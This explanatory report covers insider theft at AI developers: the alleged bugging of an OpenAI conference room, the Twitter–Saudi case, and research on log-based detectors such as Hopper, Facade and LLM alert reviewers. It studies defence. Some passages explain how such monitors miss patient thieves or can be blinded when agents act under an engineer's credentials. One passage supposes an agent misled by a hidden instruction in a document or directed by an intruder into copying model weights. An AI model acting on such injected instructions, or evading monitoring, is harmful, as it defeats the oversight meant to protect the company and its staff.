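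The review's precision depends heavily on the true share of departing employees who take something. Suppose 200 people leave a developer in a year, and the review flags 80 percent of those who took something and 10 percent of those who did not. If 12 percent took something, the review flags about 19 of them and 18 others, so just over half of those flagged took something. If only 1 percent did, it flags one or two of them and about 20 others, and precision falls to roughly one in 13.

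Twenty false alerts a year is not much work for a security team, but they harm the employees they flag, who may have copied family photos from a work laptop or saved a public paper. The fairest arrangement is to run the same search on everyone who leaves, tell staff about it in advance, and question someone only about a transfer that the records can't explain. If everyone who leaves is reviewed, the review doesn't imply that anyone is under suspicion. Managers also don't have to decide whom to trust, and xAI says it trusted Li because he was one of its earliest employees.

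The second objection is harder to answer, because some people who steal files are fired and never give notice. X Corp, which runs the former Twitter, accuses a software engineer of taking advantage of the upheaval after Musk bought the platform in 2022 to download 6 million lines of its code and start a business (Law360's *X Corp. v. Yue et al* (2025)). The company had fired her, so it had no resignation notice to act on. An employer that fires someone can choose the moment, search the logs first and close the accounts during the meeting, but it may not manage this when it dismisses many people in a hurry.

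A departure review can't catch someone who stays in the job. According to the report Stock helped write, outsiders who wanted the data had recruited about 20 percent of the thieves. An insider with a paying customer outside has good reason to stay and keep copying. To find such people, a company has to run the same searches on current staff at regular intervals. One inexpensive way is to add up everything each account has sent to personal storage over a year and ask about the largest totals. This can reveal small transfers that look harmless individually.

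## OpenAI: the hidden recorder in a conference room

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind the television in a conference room used by OpenAI's executives, and in November they said he had recorded dozens of meetings. He denies the charge. At the time of his arrest he was about to take paternity leave and had not resigned, so a review of departing staff would not have covered him. The court has scheduled his trial for 20 January 2027, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026).

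In the Google and xAI cases, the companies' logs recorded the copying, even if nobody read them in time. Access logs don't record conversations in a meeting room. Before staff found the recorder, the closest thing to a warning was a series of questions that Alfozan allegedly typed into one of OpenAI's internal AI tools.

### Two days behind a television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. About six weeks before the recorder was installed, he allegedly asked an internal "productivity agent", an AI assistant for staff, which meeting rooms held six or more people and which hosted high-level meetings. He then asked where outside partners usually met. These details come from Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026), one of the fullest accounts of the complaint. He also asked about building addresses and calendars, according to Bot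 Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

Company leaders used the room where the recorder was found to hold internal meetings and to brief government officials and business partners. Only executives and their assistants could book it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds that discussions there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical progress. Someone who overheard them could learn algorithmic insights and business plans without opening a file.

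OpenAI concluded that someone installed the recorder on about 28 September. The room had no camera that day, so no footage shows who did it. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, and on the 28th from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. Staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. It isn't publicly known why they looked there.

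OpenAI worked with the FBI and did not confront anyone at first. By 5 October there was a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television at 1:20 that afternoon. Staff had found the device five days earlier, although some later news reports describe the footage as showing him planting it. Also on 5 October, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder, and kept the recorder. He collected the bag from lost property the next day and reported several things stolen, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and some headphones. The list Gioino quotes does not mention a recorder.

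Waiting gave OpenAI stronger evidence. On 30 September it had a device and some footage of a man in the area. A week later it also had footage of him checking the hiding place and a second device found among his belongings. Google and xAI confronted their suspects first. Ding then signed a false statement and moved files to his own computer, while Li allegedly changed a password. But waiting was risky, because Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October and remained an employee until his arrest. OpenAI has not made clear whether it restricted his access to code and documents in the meantime.

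The timeline below follows the prosecutors' account except where it names another source.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alfozan joins OpenAI | Company records |
| May 2026 | A member of the Saudi royal family urges him to come home | Private WhatsApp messages |
| Mid-August 2026 | He asks about rooms and executive meetings | Log of the internal AI tool |
| Before 14 September | He buys one-way tickets for his family, according to his lawyers | Flight booking |
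| Ten days in September | He is near the executive room | Office cameras |
| 24 to 30 September | He asks a chatbot for help with a recorder | A chatbot account linked to his wife |
| About 28 September | The recorder goes in | OpenAI's own examination, and cameras outside the room |
| 30 September | Staff find it | The device |
| 5 October | He looks behind the television and leaves a bag with a second recorder | New camera in the room, and the bag |
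| 9 October | The FBI arrests him and OpenAI fires him | |
| 19 October | A judge orders him held until trial | Court record |
| 6 November | He pleads not guilty | Court record |
| 24 November | The same judge allows his release on bond | Court record |
| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to revoke the release | Court record |
| 3 December | Date set for the hearing on that request | Court record |

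### The November filings

The October complaint rested on a recording device. OpenAI copied its memory card, but nobody could recover or decrypt any of the files, so investigators could not tell whether the device had captured a conversation. Alfozan faces one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he stole a trade secret.

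In filings in late November, prosecutors said they had dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, many of which may contain trade secrets. The subjects include customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the New York Times and Bloomberg. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Prosecutors believe he was absent from many of the meetings and had no permission to attend them.

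The recorder behind the television can hardly account for all of this, because it was in place for about two days and its files were unreadable. If prosecutors are right about the dozens of recordings, most of them probably came from other devices or other rooms. OpenAI's discovery on 30 September would then have ended a series of recordings that the company had not noticed, and the two days between installation and discovery would be a poor measure of how quickly it detects eavesdropping.

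Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). The dates are important for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but press coverage does not establish when he made the uploads, what the files contained or whether OpenAI noticed at the time. An upload from a company laptop is the kind of event that Google's and xAI's systems recorded. The photographs, like those in the Ghandali case, would probably have left little trace in any log.

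OpenAI has said that it had no sign of stolen weights, code or customer data. That may be true even if every allegation is correct, because the statement doesn't cover what people said in meetings or confidential documents other than code and customer data. The company called the recorder sophisticated and said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to place others elsewhere in the office.

### His lawyers' account

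Alfozan's lawyers say he had every reason to stay in the United States, where he had lived for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. They say he and his wife planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia after their son's birth, and that he bought the one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026). But the alleged questions about meeting rooms began in mid-August, so buying the tickets in early September does not rule out that he was already planning the recording.

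His wife and son left the country the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for the flight. The defence says the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage.

Judge Alex Tse first refused bail because he doubted that losing the money would deter Alfozan from fleeing, since the Saudi government might repay him. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that the Saudi consulate had offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund Alfozan's release.

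In November Alfozan's lawyers applied again for his release, saying prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Tse released him with an ankle monitor on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026)). Tse cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

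The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that they were due to argue the request on 3 December. The bail dispute is about whether he will flee and doesn't settle whether he made the recordings. A jury could convict him without deciding whether anyone in Saudi Arabia wanted them.

### Which records could have raised an alert

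OpenAI had the log of the internal AI tool from mid-August, more than a month before anyone found the recorder. Gioino asked the company whether the questions had alerted it, and OpenAI had not replied when the article appeared. Investigators may have found the questions only later, once they had a suspect and could read back through what he had typed.

Such a log can be more revealing than the records of an ordinary office system. A booking calendar's records list the pages an employee viewed, while a question to an assistant about where outside partners usually meet records what the employee wanted to know. The assistant also saves an intruder work, since it can answer in a minute what might otherwise take an afternoon of searching calendars and floor plans. But the log still doesn't show why someone asked. A person planning a customer visit could ask the same question, and the FBI's view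 that Alfozan used the answers to choose a room to bug depends on what happened afterwards.

The chatbot questions in late September were more specific, and prosecutors say they were about building a recorder. They were asked through an account linked to his wife, whom the complaint does not charge. An employer can't normally see what its staff or their families ask a private chatbot. Gioino notes that it is not known whether the chatbot was OpenAI's ChatGPT. If it was, the company would have held the record as a service provider, but searching customers' conversations to monitor employees would be a serious intrusion on customers' privacy.

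The office cameras recorded him near the room on ten days. Those appearances look suspicious only once he is linked to a recorder, since anyone who had a desk on that corridor or regularly walked past the room to get coffee might appear more often. The afternoon of 28 September, when he was nearby for more than four hours, is stronger evidence. For the software to raise an alert, though, someone would have had to specify who had no reason to be there and match faces or badges with the room's bookings.

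A door log would have been simpler than the new camera, which filmed Alfozan inside a room he had no authority to use. Published accounts of the case don't mention a badge reader on the door, and a rule about who may book a room doesn't stop people from walking in when it is empty. With a reader, the log would have shown either a refused attempt to open the locked door or an entry with his name and the time. The reader would not have recorded him if a colleague had held the door open.

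The Dropbox uploads might have been the best chance to detect him, if they went through a company laptop or network before September. A rule about transfers to personal storage could have flagged them even if nobody had anticipated a recording in a meeting room. An alert would also have given analysts a reason to read his other records, including the August questions.

### How many honest employees ask

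OpenAI has not published how often staff ask its internal tool about rooms, so the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and each asks once a month for a room that seats six or more. A rule that flags those questions would produce 5,000 alerts a month, and nobody would read them.

A narrower rule could flag only people who ask where executives or outside partners meet, but many of them would have good reasons. A new assistant has to learn the building, a salesperson is preparing for a customer meeting, and an engineer who will present to the leadership wants to see the screen beforehand. If 2 percent of the staff ask such a question in a month, the rule would produce 100 alerts. At ten minutes each, these would take an analyst about 17 hours a month, which is manageable for a large company, though nearly all of that time would be spent on innocent people.

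The analyst could remove people who book rooms for others and people invited to a meeting there, leaving perhaps 20. Anyone who then appears near the room on many days, or sends files to personal storage, would move to the top of the list. The method's weakness is that Alfozan asked his questions in August, while the camera sightings came in September. An analyst who asked him about those questions in August would probably have heard that he was planning a meeting, and closed the alert. The company would have had to keep the closed alert and review it after the sightings.

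Security staff can respond to a weak alert like this by searching the room instead of investigating the person. If several questions in a week concern where executives meet, staff can check those rooms for devices. The search takes an hour and doesn't require accusing anyone. A company could also search its most sensitive rooms every week without waiting for an alert. Even a recorder that left no trace in the logs would then stay in place for a week at most, assuming the searchers recognised it.

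Another remedy is to limit what the assistant tells people. An engineer who can't book the executive room seldom needs to know who meets in it. OpenAI's employees had warned about wide internal access in general, and an assistant that answers anyone's questions about the leadership's habits widens that access. Refused questions would also make better alerts than answered ones, because most staff would give up after the first refusal and anyone who kept asking would stand out.

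### Recruitment by a foreign contact

Prosecutors say an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan on WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026 and tried repeatedly to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" the contact wrote in May 2026. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors take to mean he agreed. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Focal News reports that he was also in touch with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

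If the contact used the job offer to draw information out of Alfozan, this was an unusual kind of social engineering. Phishing depends on a false message or identity, but Alfozan presumably knew whom he was talking to, so teaching staff to check a sender's address would not have helped. The pressure came from a long personal relationship, an appeal to national duty and the prospect of an important job. But nobody asks for OpenAI's secrets in the messages quoted in these reports, and prosecutors have not said what he meant to do with the recordings. He may have made them on his own initiative, perhaps to be more valuable in his next job, or for some reason still unknown. A job offer from one's home country is also legal, and thousands of engineers abroad must get one every year.

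OpenAI could not have seen the messages because they were on a private service. A developer can ask staff to report approaches by foreign officials and give them someone to talk to who won't treat the report as a confession. An honest employee who feels pressured by a powerful contact then has a reason to report it, especially if relatives still live in the contact's country, but an employee who has already agreed to help will not.

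It makes more sense to apply the same monitoring to everyone who can reach a particular secret than to watch staff from particular countries more closely, as some employers may be tempted to do. An alert rule based on country of origin is unfair and weak. AI developers employ many people born abroad, nearly all of whom talk to family, visit home and deal with consulates without harming anyone. The rule would also miss insiders of other nationalities paid by the same government.

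Stock vesting is a less obvious complication. Companies vest shares over several years to retain employees, and if the messages are genuine, this helped keep Alfozan at OpenAI. He allegedly still had an employee's access while discussing a job elsewhere.

### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

Saudi officials had allegedly recruited staff at a San Francisco technology company before. In November 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, over a plot to pass private user information to the Saudi government. *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, accused them of acting as illegal agents of a foreign government, which Alfozan is not accused of.

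Abouammo managed relations with media partners in the Middle East. According to the FBI's complaint, he received a luxury watch from a Saudi official and soon afterwards looked up the contact details linked to the account of a prominent critic of the royal family. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, among other counts.

Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running, and the complaint's account of what he did relies heavily on Twitter's access records. Within about a week of meeting the same official in Washington in May 2015, he began opening users' private data in bulk, though his job gave him no need to see it. By November he had looked at more than 6,000 accounts. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for information about the users of at least 33 of them.

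Those records would have supported several alerts. A baseline for Alzabarah, or for engineers in his role, should have shown a sharp change in late May. A simple rule could have required a support ticket or fault report whenever an engineer opened a user's private details. The overlap with the police requests was even stronger evidence, because few honest employees would happen to look up 33 people of interest to the same foreign police force. But someone would have had to compare the engineering logs with the legal department's files to find it, and no one had a reason to do that until Alzabarah was already under suspicion.

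The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had first alerted Twitter to Alzabarah in late 2015. Managers questioned him on 2 December, and he said he had looked at the data out of curiosity. They took his laptop, put him on leave and had him escorted from the building. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his family, so he was not in court when Abouammo stood trial.

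Twitter had a nearly complete list of what Alzabarah had opened and could use it to warn the people affected. OpenAI has no such list for its meetings, so it must work out what a recorder captured from the recordings investigators recovered, calendars showing who met in which room, and what the participants remember saying.

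## Experiments in finding unusual access in logs

Analysts at a company with thousands of staff can read only a tiny share of each day's access records. A detector is software that scores each account's activity and ranks the results, so analysts can start with the most unusual. Researchers have tested detectors on real logs from Dropbox, Google and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and more often on logs from simulated companies. Nearly all these tests use simulated or staged attacks, because few companies know of enough real insider attacks to test with.

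### From logs to a ranked list

The software first turns log entries into features, numbers that describe what one person did in a given period, usually a day. At an AI developer, these might include the gigabytes an account read from the weight store and the number of documents it opened. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) lists 17 indicators of insider risk, including activity at unusual hours, copying to USB drives, email to outside addresses and work that doesn't fit the person's role.

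The software then compares each feature with two baselines, one from the person's own past and one from colleagues in similar jobs. The table shows this for 12 November, when the account of the invented researcher H. Peters copied 640 gigabytes of weights. The number after each ± sign is a standard deviation, which measures how much the figure normally varies. A distance of 2 means the day's figure was two standard deviations above the average.

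| Feature | Peters's usual day | A colleague's usual day | 12 November | Distance from her past | Distance from colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigabytes read from the weight store | 20 ± 40 | 100 ± 140 | 660 | 16 | 4 |
| Documents opened | 35 ± 10 | 40 ± 15 | 55 | 2 | 1 |
| Minutes of activity outside office hours | 10 ± 20 | 30 ± 40 | 70 | 3 | 1 |
| Training runs read for the first time | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

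The distances add up to 24 when her activity is compared with her own past and 8 when it is compared with her colleagues' activity. The average, 16, can serve as her score for the day. The copying is less unusual compared with her colleagues' activity because some of them regularly move large checkpoints. The software scores everyone else the same way, sorts the list, and alerts analysts to anyone above a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed score, such as 12, or it can depend on how many alerts the analysts have time to read. Lowering the threshold catches more insiders but also flags more honest people.

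A plain sum gives a signal that appears all day long as much weight as a rare one. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a better way of combining signals on a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Each signal has a score, s, which the detector reduces according to how many times a day, f, the rule behind it fires:

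w = s / (1 + f/10)

A signal with a score of 0.9 keeps a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.15 if the rule fires 50 times. The weight then raises the risk, r, attached to the person:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alert level of 0.7. Discounting common signals cut false alerts from 290 to 30 a day, and the detector found the same share of attacks.

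The risk also fades, halving every six hours in this design. When Canale lengthened that half-life from one hour to 24, false alerts rose from about 10 a day to 120. But a short half-life helps a patient thief, because the risk from one small theft fades before the next one several days later.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff who each work 250 days a year. That makes 1.25 million person-days, of which perhaps 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 90 percent of the malicious days and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent gives 9 true alerts and about 1,250 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is about 0.7 percent.

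For half the alerts to be true, the detector could raise only 9 false alerts a year. That requires a false-positive rate of 0.00072 percent, or one harmless day in about 139,000. The table assumes that the detector catches 90 percent of malicious days at every false-positive rate. This is generous because a stricter threshold normally misses more of them.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a year | False alerts per working day | Precision |
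|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,500 | 50 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 125 | One every two days | 7% |
| 0.001% | 12 or 13 | About one a month | 42% |
| 0.00072% | 9 | One every 28 days | 50% |

One analyst can read five false alerts a day, but closing about 139 harmless alerts for every true one may lead the analyst to close the true one out of habit. The workload becomes impossible when the software scores single events instead of whole days. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's detector, gives the example of a company that logs 10 million events a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, its analysts would face 10,000 false alerts every day.

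A company can improve these figures without a better detector by limiting who has access. If least privilege leaves only 200 of the 5,000 staff with access to the weights, monitoring them covers 50,000 person-days a year and produces about 50 false alerts.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two detectors to flag the same day. If each has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly flag the same day about once a year, and together they will still catch 8 of the 10 malicious days. In practice their mistakes are related, because someone who starts a new project opens unfamiliar files, moves more data and works late, all in the same week.

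Counting insiders instead of days also helps. Suppose the 10 malicious days belong to two people who each steal on five days. A strict threshold that catches only 40 percent of malicious days has a 92 percent chance of catching each thief at least once, if the chances are independent. The true figure is probably lower, because an insider whose method hides one theft will probably hide the others too. There is also no benefit when someone takes everything in one afternoon, as xAI says Xuechen Li did, because the threshold then has only one day on which to catch the theft.

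### Chains of logins at Dropbox

An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop often wants files that the employee can't open. The intruder then moves from machine to machine inside the company, collecting other people's credentials. Security teams call this lateral movement. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) built a detector for suspicious chains of logins and tested it on records from the file-storage company Dropbox.

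The records contain 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines over 15 months, from January 2019 to April 2020. Few of these gave a person access to anything. The researchers first removed print jobs, contacts with update servers and other by-products of Windows, which left about 19.5 million logins. They then removed about 16 million made by automated programs, which left about 3.5 million, with a median of 4,098 a day.

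Hopper joins these logins into paths. If someone logs in from Alice's laptop to server Y, and within 24 hours someone logs in from Y to server Z, the two logins may belong to one path. Hopper attributes that path to Alice because it began on her laptop, even if later logins use other account names. It then checks whether the path switched to credentials other than Alice's and whether it reached a machine she has not used recently, for example in the past 30 days, because an honest employee seldom does both.

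If the login from Y to Z uses Bob's credentials, and Bob has not logged in to server Y in the last 24 hours, the switch in credentials is clear. Hopper raises an alert if the path also meets the other test. The records are often ambiguous. For example, if Alice and Bob both logged in to Y that morning, either could have continued to Z.

For an ambiguous path, Hopper counts how many earlier days included the rarest login before the possible switch, how many included the rarest login from the switch onwards, and how many included any path from the first machine to the last. It uses these three counts to calculate how unusual the path is compared with those of the previous month. The security team chooses how many such alerts it wants, and the researchers set the number at an average of five a day.

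Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in the period, but its red team, security specialists who attack their own company as an exercise, had carried out one attack. The researchers added 326 simulated attacks, starting from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees. Some spread to as many machines as possible, as ransomware does, and others went directly to a valuable server. To avoid detection, many of the simulated attacks used only routes that real employees had taken before, or only the credentials of people who were logged in at the time.

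Hopper caught 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5 percent, and raised 3,560 false alerts in 396 days, about nine a day. An earlier detector that looked for rare logins raised nearly 28,000 false alerts to catch as many attacks. Hopper missed nine attacks because it had wrong information about the machines, such as who owned a laptop. The other nine attacks it missed followed routes that legitimate users had taken on at least three earlier days.

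These are good results, but the simulated attacks existed only in the data. Dropbox's analysts would have received about 3,560 false alerts in 13 months, and the only true alerts would have been for the red team's exercise. Many of the false alerts had routine causes that a team could remove, such as administrators setting up laptops for new owners at a remote office.

Hopper would also do little against the thieves in the court cases, because it discards a path as harmless if every login on it uses the employee's own credentials. It is designed to detect hijacked accounts and insiders who borrow a colleague's access, and Ho and colleagues say it works best where least privilege forces an attacker to use someone else's access. For 37 of the 50 employees, the simulated attacker found no hidden route to a valuable server.

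### Unfamiliar documents at Google

Facade, which Google has used since 2018, looks for people who use their own credentials to open something that people like them don't normally open. Hopper doesn't cover this case.

Facade describes each accessed document, database table or internal website by who opened it before and how often. It describes the employee mainly by the colleagues they meet, whose code they review, or who share their manager or budget. A neural network turns each description into a list of numbers that work like coordinates. Training adjusts the network so that the two lists lie close together for accesses that really took place. Facade scores each access by the distance between the two sets of coordinates.

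The network also needs examples of what doesn't belong together, and Google has too few known thefts to supply them. The team makes them up by shuffling the records. If Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a sales forecast, the training data also pairs Alice with the forecast and Bob with the design. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a network trained this way ranks accesses by their lift:

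lift = P(action and person's circumstances) / (P(action) × P(person's circumstances))

A low lift means that people in this position open the item less often than expected by chance, and it produces a high score. The score reflects how unusual the combination of position and item is, so a rarely read document or an employee with an unusual job is not suspicious alone.

To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks posing as insider attackers. They used their normal access to look for sensitive material outside their own work. One of the four scenarios targeted AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Investigators matched about 1,000 log events to these attacks, a third of them from the AI research scenario. The rest of the data came from the ordinary activity of more than 100,000 people, about 10 billion events a year after the team removed repetitions.

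According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Facade can find attackers with a false-positive rate below 0.01 percent per user per day. For 100,000 people, that is fewer than ten false alerts a day, which fits the team's limit of ten investigations. The invented developer with 5,000 staff would get at most 125 a year. For some single events, such as opening a sensitive document without good reason, the rate was as low as 0.0003 percent. Even this rate would produce about 80 alerts a day if Google applied it to all 10 billion events, so Facade also combines a person's unusual accesses into one score. The team accepts that such strict thresholds miss more attacks.

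The volunteers were told to look outside their own field, which is what Facade measures. An engineer who copies his own team's documents would look normal, which may help explain why Google overlooked Linwei Ding's uploads for so long. Facade also ignores what a document contains and whether someone viewed or shared it. A company that relies on such a detector still needs rules about data leaving its network.

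### CERT's simulated company

Most researchers can't get a company's logs, so they use simulated ones. CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme that studied insider thefts, publishes the most widely used set. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the size of two common versions. Release 4.2 simulates a company of 1,000 people between January 2010 and June 2011 and contains about 32.8 million log entries. Of these, 7,316 are malicious and come from 70 insiders. Release 5.2 has 2,000 people, 79.9 million entries and 99 insiders. The insiders follow a few scripts, such as leaking data, stealing intellectual property and sabotaging computers.

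Canale's simplest baselines found 89 percent of these insiders but raised 291 false alerts a day. Combining the signals reduced the false alerts to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day but also lowered the share of insiders found to about 46 percent.

Canale then ran the same detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which include attacks by a red team. Events new to the baselines, mostly an employee using a machine for the first time, occurred 32,000 times a day. Even when Canale allowed 100 false alerts a day, only one alert pointed to the red team, and it covered 19 of 169 attack cases. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Los Alamos test used only logins, while CERT's logs also cover files, email, web browsing and USB drives, though real companies also have gaps in their records.

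The Google team gives a reason to distrust good results on CERT's data. The harmless activity was randomly sampled from assumed probabilities, so it is much more predictable than that of a real workforce. In the data, nobody reorganises a department or spends a week helping another team in a crisis. A detector will therefore raise fewer false alerts on this data than it would in a real office.

The simulated company also has an unrealistically high share of malicious insiders. In release 4.2, they make up one employee in 14, and *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) calls the release a "dense" dataset for this reason. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would have about 350 malicious insiders.

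The scripts are also old. In CERT's company, the USB drive is the main physical way to take data out, whereas Ding and Li allegedly or admittedly used cloud storage.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026), a newer simulated dataset, includes records from the system that handles sign-ins, which CERT's data lacks. It also includes cases where the pieces of evidence appear several days apart.

Results can fail to carry over even within one simulation. Canale's complete system found 88 percent of attacks of the types its rules were written for, but only 17 percent of other types. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger and still allowed only ten false alerts a day, the share of attacks one detector found fell from 62 to 32 percent, because there was ten times as much harmless activity that could trigger false alerts.

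### Language models as log analysts

People change projects and jobs, so analysts have to keep adjusting the baselines by hand. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that AI agents could take over this work, interpret each person's activity based on their role and current task, and explain why an event looks suspicious. Researchers have tried using language models both to detect unusual access and to review alerts from other detectors.

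Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, turned each simulated worker's day into a short text and trained a model on the days of harmless workers. The model then predicts a new day's text one word fragment at a time. The score is the average surprise over the T fragments:

s = −(1/T) × Σ log p(fragment | all earlier fragments)

The text contains a list of what the worker did and a profile of the worker that includes simulated personality scores. When the score covered both, it ranked an insider's malicious day above one of the same person's normal days about 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When it covered only the behaviour, the figure rose to 85 percent. The score that included the profile partly measured who the person was, so at a real company, an employee with an unusual background could get a high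 score for an ordinary day.

Alghamdi and colleagues used two language models on CERT's release 5.2. One rated every group of ten consecutive log entries on the 17 indicators, and the other read the ratings in order and decided which groups were malicious. The best pairing found 94.5 percent of the malicious groups, with a precision of 48.6 percent. But 46 percent of the sample was malicious, so flagging every group would have given a precision of 46 percent. The published figures imply that the best pairing flagged about 86 percent of the harmless groups. The researchers expect lower precision on a realistic stream of logs. A single model that read the raw entries did much worse.

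RedChronos, a system that several Chinese researchers developed with the social media company Xiaohongshu, performed much better. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *RedChronos* that it found 98.7 percent of malicious samples in release 4.2, with a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent and a precision of 93 percent, but they limited the harmless samples to fewer than 20,000. If the same rates held for all 32.8 million entries, the system would raise about 720,000 false alerts and its precision would be about 1 percent. The choice of model also affected the results greatly. With the same instructions, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, flagged 64 percent of the harmless samples.

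Xiaohongshu also used RedChronos on its own logs, and Li and colleagues estimate that it cut the number of log samples staff had to analyse by about 90 percent. This evidence comes from a real company, but it covers only workload, which would fall just as much if staff discarded 90 percent of the samples at random. Li and colleagues don't report how many real threats the system found or missed there, so the result can't be compared with Hopper's.

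Canale measured both effects in the simulated company. A language model that reviewed every alert cut false alerts from about 33 a day to about 3. It also closed true alerts, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks already detected from the analysts' list, depending on the model. Results were better when the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts and the model could close others only if it stated high confidence. With Google's Gemini 4, this arrangement reduced false alerts from about 18 a day to 6 and lost none of the 127 detected attacks in the first three simulations. In three further simulations, it lost 4 of 128.

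*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a similar precaution. One AI agent proposes a decision on an alert, another challenges it separately, and a third judges between them. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on. An AI developer could adopt the same principle with little lost time, since an analyst needs only a few minutes to check a false alert but may never learn of a theft that the software dismissed.

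### AI agents working under an engineer's name

Engineers increasingly hand work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use the engineer's credentials. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that nobody can then tell from later logs whether the agent or the engineer took an action.

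Suppose an employee normally opens 35 documents a day, and one night she asks an AI agent to summarise every experiment of the past year. The agent opens 3,000 documents between midnight and two in the morning. A detector that compares this with her baseline will raise an alert, as it will for every colleague who tries the agent. After a month of such nights, 3,000 documents will fall within her baseline. A thief who takes over her account can then copy 500 in an evening without triggering an alert.

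Agents could also weaken detectors that rely on colleagues' habits. Facade represents each document by a list of its past readers. If agents read widely under their owners' names, these lists will include many people who have never seen the document, and almost any new reader may begin to look normal.

An alert about Peters's account is also harder to investigate when an agent may have been using it, because four different causes would leave the same entry in the weight store's log. Peters may have asked for the copying, the agent may have misunderstood her, a hidden instruction in a document may have misled it, or an intruder may have been directing it, as the Hacktron researchers directed an OpenAI employee's coding agent.

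Several groups therefore propose giving each agent its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the person who authorised the work and the agent doing it. One common type of digital credential already has a field for this. The table shows how separate agent identities would affect the log.

| Credential the agent uses | Account name in the log | What the analyst learns |
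|---|---|---|
| Peters's own | hpeters | Peters or something acting for her copied the file |
| One account for all agents | code-agent | An agent copied it, for an unknown person |
| Its own, issued on Peters's authority | agent-7731 for hpeters | This agent copied it, on Peters's authority |

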